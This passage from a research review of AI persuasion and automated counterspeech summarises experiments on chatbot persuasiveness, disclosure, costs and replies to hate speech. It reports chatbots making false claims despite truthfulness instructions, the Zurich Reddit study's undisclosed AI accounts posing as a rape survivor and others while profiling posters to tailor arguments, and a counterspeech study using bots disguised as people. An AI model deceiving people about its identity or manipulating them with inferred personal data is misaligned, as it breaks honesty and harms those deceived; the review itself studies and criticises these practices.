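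With the most persuasive combination of settings, the chatbot made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or between six and seven, were false. Across the experiments, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. If an operator deleted the false claims without replacing them, the chatbot might therefore lose about 2 of its 15.9 points. This estimate is rough because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing strategies, not from deleting claims. It also leaves out the work of finding the false claims before anyone reads them.

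Some chatbots may not need so many facts to persuade people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer models the same fact-heavy instruction in two experiments with 19,145 people, and found it no better overall than simply asking the model to persuade. In the second experiment, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 was unusually likely to suggest actions, such as calling a state representative, which a chatbot can do without being dishonest. Conversations with such suggestions shifted opinion more, though the chatbots may have made them mainly to people who were already changing their minds.

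Telling a chatbot to be honest doesn't guarantee that it will be. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had voters in three countries talk to chatbots that supported one of the leading candidates. As 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* reported, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris in the 2024 US presidential race, about four times the effect of video advertisements in the two previous elections. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Donald Trump. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

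In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more false claims, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published with the research, warned that political persuasion by AI can exploit gaps in what the models know. So a well-meaning operator can mislead people by accident, and more on some subjects than on others.

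### Leaving the work to people

Defenders could avoid some of these problems by using human persuaders, as Benesch and Buerger would prefer for counterspeech. But in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that humans are now less persuasive than AI in written conversation. Across four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, AI moved opinion 8.2 points more than randomly recruited members of an online panel did, and 5.6 points more than the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

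The AI also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing, and the best could win £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent about eight more hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they were still 4.1 points behind. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

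The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost at once, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words and made it wait as long as a person would need, it only tied with the coached debaters. Replies under a social media post are usually short, so an AI may be no more persuasive there than a skilled person, though it could still answer far more posts.

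### Telling people what the chatbot wants

Attackers seem to gain little in a one-to-one chat by hiding that their chatbot is a machine. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. It told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a person. The two versions were equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later.

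Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, separated this kind of disclosure from telling people what the chatbot is for. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and used the fact-heavy instruction. The researchers presented the chatbot as campaign outreach and chose 60 policy issues on which Hackenburg and colleagues had found fairly strong effects.

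One group saw no label. Before the chat, a second group saw a card saying that their partner was an AI, and a banner repeated this throughout. A third group's card also said that the chatbot had been told to change their opinion and not to reveal this aim during the conversation. It named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points) |
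|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no measurable difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. But in every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% of people knew they had been talking to an AI, so they learned almost nothing new from the label.

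Learning the chatbot's aim and instructions halved the effect. People in this group found the chatbot more manipulative and colder, and argued with it more in their heads. They did not leave early, and wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, they rated the campaign's methods about a third of a point less acceptable on a seven-point scale, and supported stronger penalties by about the same amount.

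In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its arguments against conspiracy theories. The experiment was too small to rule out that this halved the arguments' effect, but the reduction it found was much smaller, so the difference between the findings is probably real.

The content of the warnings is a likely reason. The British participants learned that the campaign had told its chatbot to hide its purpose, which is a good reason to distrust both the campaign and the chatbot. The experiment can't separate the effect of learning about this instruction from the effect of learning the purpose itself. A benevolent agent wouldn't be told to hide anything, so it might lose much less than half its effect by being open.

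The effect of a warning may also depend on the subject. Whether NASA faked the Moon landings is a question of fact, and someone with an obvious agenda can still have good evidence. Policy questions depend partly on values, and people may resist more when they feel that someone is trying to choose their values for them, a response psychologists call *reactance*. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has compared the same warning on both kinds of subject.

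Honesty may also damage an operator's reputation. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) told 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom about a campaign's plans to contact voters. They varied whether the contact would inform or persuade, and whether a person or an AI would make it. People trusted the organisation less when it openly planned to persuade voters, and also when it planned to use an AI.

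In the later chatbot experiment, the AI label alone brought no such penalty, perhaps because people who didn't see the label also knew they were talking to an AI. A health agency or an election authority needs public trust for its other work, so a persuasive chatbot could do it more harm than good. The operator of a malicious chatbot is usually anonymous and has no such trust to lose.

### What European law requires

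Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, but it doesn't require a chatbot to reveal that it is trying to persuade them. A separate EU regulation requires political advertisers to name their sponsors and, when they use personal data to target people, to explain how they do so. But it doesn't cover chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest extending its approach to persuasive AI, with binding disclosures that auditors can check.

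Judging by the experiment, the current duty barely reduces an honest chatbot's persuasiveness, so it also does little to protect people from a dishonest one. A label might be more useful on a social media feed, where readers often can't tell who or what wrote a post, but the experiment did not test that.

Malicious operators can ignore the law, especially if they work from outside the EU or run an open model on their own computers, so a stronger rule would bind mainly the defenders. Suppose an attacker's chatbot doesn't disclose its aim and moves people by 12.6 points. If a defender's chatbot discloses everything and moves the same people back by 6.3, it undoes half the harm. This assumes that the two chatbots are equally persuasive in opposite directions and that everyone talks to both. Neither assumption is likely to hold in practice.

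### When both sides use a chatbot

Each participant in the experiments by Lin and colleagues talked to a chatbot that supported one candidate, so the experiments don't show what happens when someone hears both sides. In the closest AI experiment, by Costello and colleagues, a chatbot promoted a conspiracy theory, and a correction straight afterward more than reversed the chatbot's effect.

Older research on political messages gives a partial answer. In 2007 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman reported experiments in which people read arguments for and against policies, such as letting a hate group hold a rally. Strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out, and a strong argument beat a weak one even when people saw the weak one more often. But in 2010 they reported that when days or weeks separated the messages, the earlier message's effect had often faded,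 and people's opinions mostly followed the most recent one.

If this also applies to chatbots, the side that speaks last before a decision has an advantage. Suppose an attacker moves someone by 10 points and 40% of that remains a month later, in line with Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up. A defender who then moves the person 10 points the other way would more than undo the remaining 4 points. The delay from verifying a campaign before answering it could even help the defender, if the answer still arrives before the vote.

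Two sides using the same chatbot may not be equally persuasive. In the second experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, chatbots argued against whatever view a person held on the minimum wage or on tuition fees for illegal immigrants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support by 26.2 percentage points among people who had opposed the policy, but raised opposition by 11.8 points among people who had supported it. The other three models also did better when arguing for the more liberal position. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether this came from the models, the participants or the choice of issues. On these issues, at least, a defender using Claude to argue the conservative side would have undone less than half of the shift Claude produced for the liberal side.

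A chatbot can also push some people further from its position. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had 336 people discuss US defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same facts, but one framed them to favour cuts, one to favour increases and one neutrally. A third of the conservatives who talked to the pro-cuts chatbot kept or hardened their original position, as did over half of the liberals who talked to the pro-increase one.

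The study was small and exploratory, and used a 2024 model. Much larger experiments have found that opponents usually move towards the chatbot's position. In the comparison with expert humans, 48% of the people who had opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it. But those averages could hide a minority who become more opposed, and a defender who uses the wrong moral language for an audience might make that minority larger.

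### Getting people to talk at all

Researchers measured all these effects in people they had recruited for a study. David Rand, a co-author of the voter experiments, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it, and he considers that engagement hard to get. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a May 2026 paper on AI and online information, likewise predicts that most people will keep reading little political news and that lasting shifts in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve.

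Chen, Kalla and colleagues tried to measure the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on an advertisement on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. A later advertisement, which offered $1 to anyone who took part, reached 8,253 people. Of these, 102 wrote at least one message and 73, fewer than 1 in 100, wrote two or more.

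To turn these results into a cost per person persuaded, the researchers assumed that each conversation would raise support by 5 percentage points, roughly the effect that remained after about a month in their survey experiment.

| How the campaign finds people | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid invitation on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Invitation on Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
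| Paid participants on the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | none needed | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the video, but this depends heavily on how much of the video's effect in a survey would carry over to real advertising. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate that share. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the lowest figure for the video but assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect outside the survey. With the median answer, the video would cost about $7 per person persuaded, and the chatbot would cost roughly seven to ten times as much.

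Newer chatbots would reduce the gap somewhat. In the 2026 experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, newer chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points on the immigration question, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But a campaign still has to find people who will talk to a chatbot. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and a campaign whose chatbot talked to all of them would gain an estimated 5,500 votes. Showing the paid Meta invitation to 130 million Americans would gain about 57,000.

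Disclosure would limit how much harm a defending chatbot offsets, but far less than low participation would, since 99% of the people who saw the paid invitation never talked to the chatbot. Suppose all 8,253 people who saw the invitation had earlier read a false story, and the chatbot completely undid the story's effect in the 73 who held a conversation of two messages or more. It would have offset 0.9% of the harm. If disclosing its aim halved the chatbot's effect, it would have offset a little over 0.4%.

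An attacker who relies on people choosing to chat has the same difficulty. But an attacker willing to deceive can join existing discussions by posing as someone the participants would want to hear from. So deceit may help attackers more by giving them access to an audience than by making each message more persuasive.

### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used this kind of deceit for what they considered a good purpose. They wanted to know how persuasive AI was outside the laboratory, partly to warn of what malicious operators could do with it. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a point called a delta to any reply that changes their view.

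The researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers later said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Some comments described personal experience that no AI could have, under invented personas that included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers used another model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, so that the AI could tailor its argument.

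In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. This result is weak evidence. The researchers withdrew the paper before publication, so it never went through checks that could have exposed mistakes. They compared the AI comments with whatever people on the forum happened to write, including casual remarks. A delta is also a public gesture from someone who has asked to be persuaded, and is little evidence of what they believe a month later. The result also does not show that the false identities helped, because the study did not compare the same arguments with and without them.

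The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. Many members were angry that they had discussed personal matters with invented people and had been studied without their consent. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication of the results. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make formal legal demands. The university formally warned the lead researcher and said its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish.

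They had read every comment before it went out to make sure it was not harmful, and they were trying to help people recognise manipulation. The people they had deceived still found the deception unacceptable. An openly labelled AI might have been less welcome on the forum from the start, but it would not have given members a new reason to wonder which of the other people they had talked to were real.

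## Automated replies to hate speech

People who post racist abuse usually haven't asked others to argue with them, unlike people who post on r/changemyview, and few would agree to a nine-minute chat with a bot. A defender can still reply to their posts. Social media sites normally notify an author when someone replies, so the defender doesn't have to advertise for people to talk to, as Chen, Kalla and colleagues did. But the reply has to work in a sentence or two, on someone who may be angry.

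*Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a review, found that some studies reported less hate after such replies and others reported more. The results depended heavily on how researchers measured success, who replied and what kind of reply they wrote. Field experiments give the most useful evidence, because people who say in a survey that they would behave better don't always do so.

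### Scripted replies from 2017 to 2021

The political scientist Kevin Munger published one of the first of these experiments, *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, in 2017. He found about 240 white men on Twitter who had aimed a racist slur at other users, and rebuked them from accounts he controlled. Every account sent the same short message, which reminded the man that his language hurt real people. The accounts differed only in whether they appeared to belong to a white man or a Black man, and in whether they had hardly any followers or about 500.

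Only rebukes from the popular white accounts clearly reduced use of the slur, by about 0.3 uses per man per day over the next week. Men who revealed something about their identity in their profiles used the slur more often after a rebuke from an unpopular Black account.

These results pose a problem for benevolent agents, because the race and popularity that made the message effective were both fake. An openly labelled AI has no race, and a harasser loses no standing among his peers by ignoring it.

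In 2021 the psychologist Michał Bilewicz and colleagues published a test of a bot that detected and answered personal attacks on two Reddit forums, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026) describes the bot's replies as expressing disapproval, appealing to social norms or reminding people that others have feelings. One reply suggested that "using kinder words might be the way to go". The replies reduced the share of verbal aggression. But people often make personal attacks in the heat of an argument, and someone who posts hatred of a whole group may be harder to influence.

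In another 2021 experiment, Dominik Hangartner and colleagues tested replies on 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted xenophobic messages. They randomly assigned each user to one of four groups. One group received appeals to empathy, and another received warnings, such as a reminder that people they cared about could see the post. The third received humorous replies, including a picture of two birds with the words "Please, Sir, stop tweeting", and the fourth received no reply.

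Appeals to empathy increased the deletion of old xenophobic posts by 0.2 standard deviations and reduced the number of new ones over four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations. Both effects are small. The warnings and jokes had no consistent effect. The 2024 conversations about conspiracy theories had effects several times as large, but these were changes in belief rather than behaviour, among people who had agreed to talk.

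### AI replies under Polish tweets

The scripted messages were not tailored to what each person had written. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write a new reply to each post. For almost four weeks in August and September 2023, their system searched Polish Twitter for hateful tweets about Ukrainian refugees and randomly chose which ones to answer. GPT-4 wrote replies of up to 200 characters, using 23 articles that the researchers had checked. The account was openly identified as a bot. It answered 753 hateful tweets, and the researchers left 729 others unanswered for comparison.

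Podolak and colleagues measured how readers responded by dividing a tweet's new likes by its new views over six days. Among original tweets that gained at least ten views, the unanswered ones received 3.46 likes per 100 views and the answered ones 2.66, which is 23% lower. They did not measure whether the people who posted the tweets changed their behaviour.

This result is much weaker than it sounds. Among original tweets that gained at least 100 views, the drop was only 8% and could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the many other replies under popular tweets dilute the effect of the bot's reply. The bot also had no significant effect when the hateful tweet was itself a reply to someone else.

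The median tweet in the main comparison gained about 80 views. For a tweet with so few views, a 23% drop in likes amounts to less than one like. The most popular tweet gained 240,651 views, roughly 3,000 times as many. So if the bot reduced approval of hateful tweets, it did so mainly on tweets that few people saw.

The bot also prompted more replies from other users. Original tweets that it answered received about two and a half times as many replies per view as those it didn't, and answered tweets that were themselves replies received almost five times as many. These differences, too, were clear only when the researchers included tweets with few views. Podolak and colleagues suspect that many of the extra replies came from the tweet's author or from people already in the discussion. They saw no sign that the hateful tweets were shown to more people as a result, as might happen on a platform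 that rewards engagement. The median answered tweet had slightly fewer views than the median unanswered one.

The experiment also shows that running such a bot responsibly requires human review. Each reply cost less than five cents to generate, but a person had to approve it within 45 minutes. The reviewers rejected 406 of the 1,282 replies, including 238 (almost one in five of the total) to tweets that were not hateful. The system had made no such mistakes when the researchers tested it on labelled examples. Without the reviewers, it would have wrongly accused hundreds of people of hate speech. Other rejected replies were off topic, were of poor quality or contained invented facts. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but across a whole platform even a 1% error rate would mean many false accusations.

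### An experiment that reported a backfire

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, asked whether replies that a model tailors to each post change the people who write hate speech. Their experiment was considerably larger than the earlier ones. In June and July 2024, they searched Twitter/X for hateful posts using a list of keywords, checked each post by hand and excluded probable bots and people who rarely posted. They analysed 2,664 users, whom they had randomly assigned to five conditions:

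1. no reply
2. a fixed message appealing to empathy, for example by asking the person to imagine such words aimed at someone they love
3. a fixed message warning that such posts could have consequences, such as damage to the person's reputation
4. an appeal to empathy that an AI wrote in response to the particular post
5. a warning that an AI wrote in response to the particular post

Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the AI replies, which were two or three short sentences long. The researchers posted all the messages from accounts designed to look like ordinary people's, with gender-neutral names. These accounts also posted about sunsets and shared content from NASA. The people who received the replies learned about the experiment only after it ended.

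The researchers followed each user for two weeks. They measured whether the user had deleted the original post, how many hateful posts a classifier found among up to 100 of the user's latest posts, and how much the *toxicity* of the user's posts had changed. Toxicity is a Google tool's score for how likely a comment is to make others leave a discussion.

| Reply | Users who deleted the original post | Average number of hateful posts afterwards | Average change in toxicity |
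|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Fixed empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| AI-written empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Fixed warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| AI-written warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

Bär and colleagues then adjusted for differences between the users, such as how much hate they had posted before. For each comparison, they reported a *p-value*, the probability of finding a difference at least that large if the replies had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

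The fixed warning reduced hateful posts by 1.03 per user (p = 0.022), or about 11%. The AI-written appeal to empathy made people 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete the original post (p = 0.035). None of the replies significantly changed toxicity compared with sending no reply.

The AI-written replies also did worse than the fixed ones on some measures. People who received an AI-written warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than people who received a fixed warning (p = 0.032). Toxicity rose by 2.8 percentage points more after AI-written empathetic replies than after fixed empathetic replies (p = 0.048).

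### Whether "backfire" is the right word

Only the drop in deleted posts counts as a backfire. If the five groups were about the same size, roughly 38 people who received no reply deleted their post, compared with about 20 who received the AI-written appeal to empathy. The fixed appeal to empathy lowered deletions by almost as much (2.6 percentage points), but the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). So if the effect is real, it probably comes from appealing to empathy and has little to do with AI. Over the next two weeks, the group that received the AI-written appeals posted slightly less hate than the group that received no reply, but the difference was not significant.

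People who received the AI-written warning wrote an average of 9.16 hateful posts, almost the same as the 9.07 among people who received no reply. The AI-written warning looks bad mainly because the fixed warning did well, so the comparison between the two warnings is not evidence of a backfire either.

Chance is a serious alternative explanation for all of these findings. Bär and colleagues compared four kinds of reply with no reply on three outcomes, then compared AI-written with fixed replies on the same outcomes, for a total of 18 comparisons. If the replies had no effect, about one comparison would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05. Four did, with p-values between 0.022 and 0.048. None would meet the threshold of about 0.003 set by the strictest common correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between the two warnings was also no longer significant (p = 0.107) when the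 researchers allowed the effects to differ for paying subscribers.

The same doubt applies to the benefit of the fixed warning. Bär and colleagues based their fixed messages on those of Hangartner's team, who had found that empathy worked and warnings didn't. The newer experiment found the opposite. Either the right approach changed completely in a few years, or at least one of these small effects is due to chance.

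The experiment is good evidence that this model's replies did not noticeably improve people's behaviour, but only weak evidence that they made it worse, so the "may" in the paper's title is appropriate. Obermaier and colleagues are less careful. They write that replies which seemed inauthentic or deceptive in this experiment "further entrenched hateful views", but Bär and colleagues measured neither how authentic the replies seemed nor what anyone believed.

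### Why the AI replies may have failed

Bär and colleagues offer several explanations, none of which their experiment tested. Twitter/X had reportedly become more hostile since the earlier experiments, so users may have had less to fear from behaving badly. People may also have recognised the replies as AI. Earlier research suggests that people spot AI-written text more easily when it is tailored to them, and that they often dislike expressions of empathy from a machine. The sender may matter even more for a warning, which works by reminding people of what others will accept. Munger's results support this last point.

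If the problem was that people recognised the AI, labelling replies as AI-written could make matters worse. Unlike the participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who get an unexpected reply on social media usually don't know that an AI wrote it, so they would learn this from the label.

The content of the replies may matter too. *Just the Facts* found that evidence and reasoned argument accounted for most of the persuasive effect, but Bär and colleagues told their model to express empathy or warn of consequences in 30 to 40 words. When one user called Joe Biden a Nazi, the AI replied that the label was disrespectful to people who had suffered under the Nazi regime. That reply contained almost nothing that could change the mind of someone who already disagreed.

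But better arguments might not have helped much. Many hateful posts, unlike conspiracy theories, make no claims that a chatbot can check. Another user in the experiment had written only a two-word insult to Islam. A model's explanation of why this is offensive would probably have told the user nothing new.

The experiment used only one model, from 2024. The researchers also tried GPT-4 and saw no real difference in the quality of its replies. Current models write better, but that may not matter much if the problem is that people don't want a stranger or a machine to correct them.

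### Polite and hostile replies on Reddit

*The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (Lee, 2024) describes a study that the University of Southern California announced in October 2024. The researchers looked at newcomers to 25 hateful forums that Reddit has since banned. Polite replies had little or no effect on whether newcomers stayed, while hostile replies that attacked the newcomer made them about 10% more likely to leave. These findings question most advice on counterspeech, which recommends politeness.

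Keith Burghardt, one of the researchers, did not recommend hostility. He warned that it could start long exchanges of insults, or drive people to more extreme forums where nobody would challenge them. Someone who left Reddit for such a forum would count as a success in this study, even if their views had hardened.

The result about hostility did not hold up in a larger analysis. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, including Burghardt, 2024), as revised for publication in 2026, covers 104 hateful forums and 49,539 newcomers whose first comment contained hate speech. The researchers matched these newcomers in groups of three, based on what they had written, how active they had been on Reddit and how busy the discussion was. In each group, one person had received counterspeech, one had received some other reply and one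 had received no reply.

In this version, counterspeech made newcomers 2.0% less likely to post in another discussion on the same forum. The effect was also 2.0% for civil counterspeech alone. Hostile counterspeech alone had no detectable effect, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule one out in either direction. There was no sign that hostile replies worked better than civil ones, and there was clearer evidence that more hostile replies drew more hostile answers.

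The study was observational, so the people who received counterspeech may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not see. They also can't tell whether people who stopped posting had changed their minds, moved elsewhere or merely gone quiet. Newcomers are probably the easiest members to discourage, since they have no reputation in the group to protect.

Hickey and colleagues also found that a newcomer who received a reply containing hate speech was 3.1% more likely to keep posting. If the two effects add up, one piece of counterspeech offsets about two thirds of the encouragement from one hateful reply. But only about 7% of the comments and replies in a hand-labelled sample were counterspeech. A bot could easily write more of it, but the moderators of a hateful forum could easily ban the bot.

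Other evidence supports civil replies but doesn't show that they need to be especially kind. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, an analysis of more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter, found the least hate after plain opinions without insults, even when the opinions contained no facts.

In the most encouraging recent field experiment, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) reported that replies asking people to see things from a minority group's point of view reduced both hate speech and its amplification (*Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups reduces hate*). This makes it less likely that the result of the 2021 empathy experiment was a fluke, though it is not fully independent confirmation because several of the researchers worked on both studies.

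The conflict with Bär and colleagues' findings remains. Differences in the messages could explain it, and so could how common hate speech was on the platform. Hickey and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that hate speech on Twitter rose by 50% after Elon Musk took over the company and loosened moderation. A reply telling a user that people on the platform don't talk that way has little force where hate speech is common.

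We can't tell from this evidence how a current model would perform. The field experiments by Podolak's and Bär's teams used GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are now far behind the best models. In May 2026, Obermaier and colleagues wrote that only a handful of studies had tested how real users respond to AI-generated counterspeech.

### The people reading along

The counterspeakers Buerger interviewed write mainly for onlookers. This makes sense because a hateful post has one author but may have thousands of readers, most of whom have less invested in it. Replies that have no effect on the author might still be worthwhile, since they might persuade readers that the post is wrong, show them that others disagree with it or encourage them to object. In one survey that Obermaier and colleagues cite, only 25% of Germans who had seen hate speech online had responded to it.

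In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how a bot that replies to hate speech affects people who usually stay silent. They recruited 52 such people in China, aged 18 to 27, who were interested in sensitive topics and didn't endorse hate speech. Each participant read eight hateful posts on a copy of the question-and-answer site Zhihu. After each post, they saw a reply written by GPT-5 from an account called "Civilbot", which was labelled as belonging to the platform.

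Participants found the bot fairly credible, giving it 3.33 out of 5, but rated the strength of its reasons at only 2.84. Many said its arguments were shallow or missed the point. After reading its replies, participants were only slightly more confident in answering hate speech and only slightly more willing to join the discussion. Even these small gains may not be due to the bot, because every participant saw a reply to every post, and people may answer a question differently the second time just because they have been asked it before.

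Replies that used facts and reasoning scored higher than those that expressed emotion, which is consistent with the finding in *Just the Facts*. Some participants found it absurd for a bot to declare that it stood with a group under attack. "If a real person says it, I believe they mean it," one said. This supports Benesch and Buerger's argument that counterspeech is valuable partly because people are standing up for one another. Obermaier and colleagues suggest that AI supply facts and logical arguments while people express empathy and solidarity.

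The interviews also showed that the bot's replies could affect whether participants wanted to write their own, which the ratings could miss. A good reply encouraged some participants to join in, but others felt they no longer needed to, and several said they would rather "like" the bot's comment than write one. A poor reply made some people less confident that they could do better, though it provoked others into correcting it. If bot replies mostly replace human ones, a platform could end up with more counterspeech but fewer people willing to speak up. The study had 52 participants and didn't use a real forum, so it can't show which response is most common.

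Of these field trials, only Podolak's experiment measured onlookers' behaviour, and it used likes, which are a crude measure. Someone may agree with a hateful tweet without liking it, or decide not to like it because an argument has started underneath. None of the AI experiments here measured whether a reply made readers less prejudiced or helped the people under attack.

Tailoring might still make replies more convincing to readers. Bär and colleagues gave their model only the hateful post. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (July 2026), Cima, Miaschi and colleagues tested whether more context would help. They used Llama 2 13B, an older and smaller model, to reply in 36 ways to 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. Some versions of the system could see earlier messages in the discussion or the author's past posts. Others had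 extra training on examples of counterspeech or Reddit conversations.

About 4,800 people recruited online rated replies from seven of the versions. Half saw only the toxic comment and the reply, and the rest also saw some of the context. In the first group, replies that drew on both the discussion and the past posts of the comment's author scored slightly but significantly better than basic replies for their likely effect on that author. In the second group, only replies that drew on the discussion alone scored significantly better on this question. The first group did not rate either kind of reply significantly better at persuading bystanders.

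The raters were guessing how other people would react and did not report any change in their own views. They also agreed with one another very little. The study therefore doesn't contradict Bär and colleagues, who measured people's behavior. People may also find a public reply based on their past posts intrusive, even when a bot sends it openly. The Zurich researchers used a similar approach on r/changemyview.

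The extra training made the replies worse. One version had the same information as the best-rated one, but had also trained on counterspeech and Reddit conversations. About 91% of its replies neither asked the commenter to behave differently nor appealed to any rule, and 8.6% were toxic. Yet this version was among the best on the automatic measures used to compare all 36 versions, such as how closely a reply matched the topic of the comment. The automatic rankings did not agree with the human ones, and in one comparison they were nearly the reverse. A defender who sends thousands of replies a day can't ask people to rate each one, and if they rely on automatic measures like these, they could choose a system that insults the people it is supposed to calm down.

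## German volunteers against an organised troll group

The field experiments on hate speech tested replies from one account at a time. An AI swarm would act as a group, and its opponents might need to do the same. The best-documented contest between two organised groups took place on German Twitter in 2018, when thousands of volunteers joined together to answer a far-right network that coordinated harassment.

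### The two groups

Reconquista Germanica was a far-right network that met on Discord, a chat service originally built for gamers. The YouTuber Nikolai Alexander invited his 33,000 subscribers to its server in September 2017, shortly before a federal election. BuzzFeed News' *A German YouTuber Tried To Make His Far-Right Hashtag Go Viral* reported that about 1,500 people gathered there over one weekend, and that moderators told them the main aim was to support Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a populist anti-immigration party. The server had about 5,000 users by February 2018, according to DW's *How far-right trolls targeted Germany's elections* (2018).

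In a first-hand account published by Scroll.in, the extremism researcher Julia Ebner describes how the network's recruiters interviewed her by voice call before admitting her to a "virtual army" with ranks. Leaders issued daily orders, and each member usually ran several accounts. One set of instructions recommended young women fresh from university as victims and suggested insulting their families. *Hate at the Push of a Button* (2020), a report by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, identified three major hate campaigns by right-wing extremists in early 2018 and said that Reconquista Germanica and related groups spread them.

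In April 2018 a team of journalists exposed the network in a documentary, *Lösch Dich* ("Delete Yourself"). Soon afterwards the television satirist Jan Böhmermann announced a counter-movement, Reconquista Internet, and posted a link to its Discord server. More than 8,700 people joined within three hours, according to the Dangerous Speech Project's *Reconquista Internet*, and about 62,000 had registered by 10 May. Only 4,000 to 5,000 stayed active over the first few months, and by the end of July the movement had split into smaller groups.

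Members of Reconquista Internet shared links to tweets where someone was under attack, and others joined the discussion. The group gave no orders about whom to answer or what to write, but its code of conduct asked members to act with respect, "love, and reason". The Bundestag's *Haltung der Bundesregierung zur Aktion „Reconquista Internet“ eines ZDF-Fernsehmoderators* (2018) reprints a parliamentary question in which AfD politicians complained that Böhmermann had also urged people to block or report a large number of Twitter accounts.

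### Teaching a program to tell them apart

Researchers usually need people to label thousands of tweets before a program can learn to recognise hate speech. Garland, Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues (2020), in *Countering hate on social media*, avoided this by labelling each tweet according to the group its account was linked to. They labelled about 4.7 million tweets from 2,120 accounts linked to Reconquista Germanica as hate, and another 4.3 million from about 1,500 accounts linked to Reconquista Internet as counterspeech. They found the Reconquista Internet accounts through the contacts of 103 known members and the badges that supporters put in their profiles.

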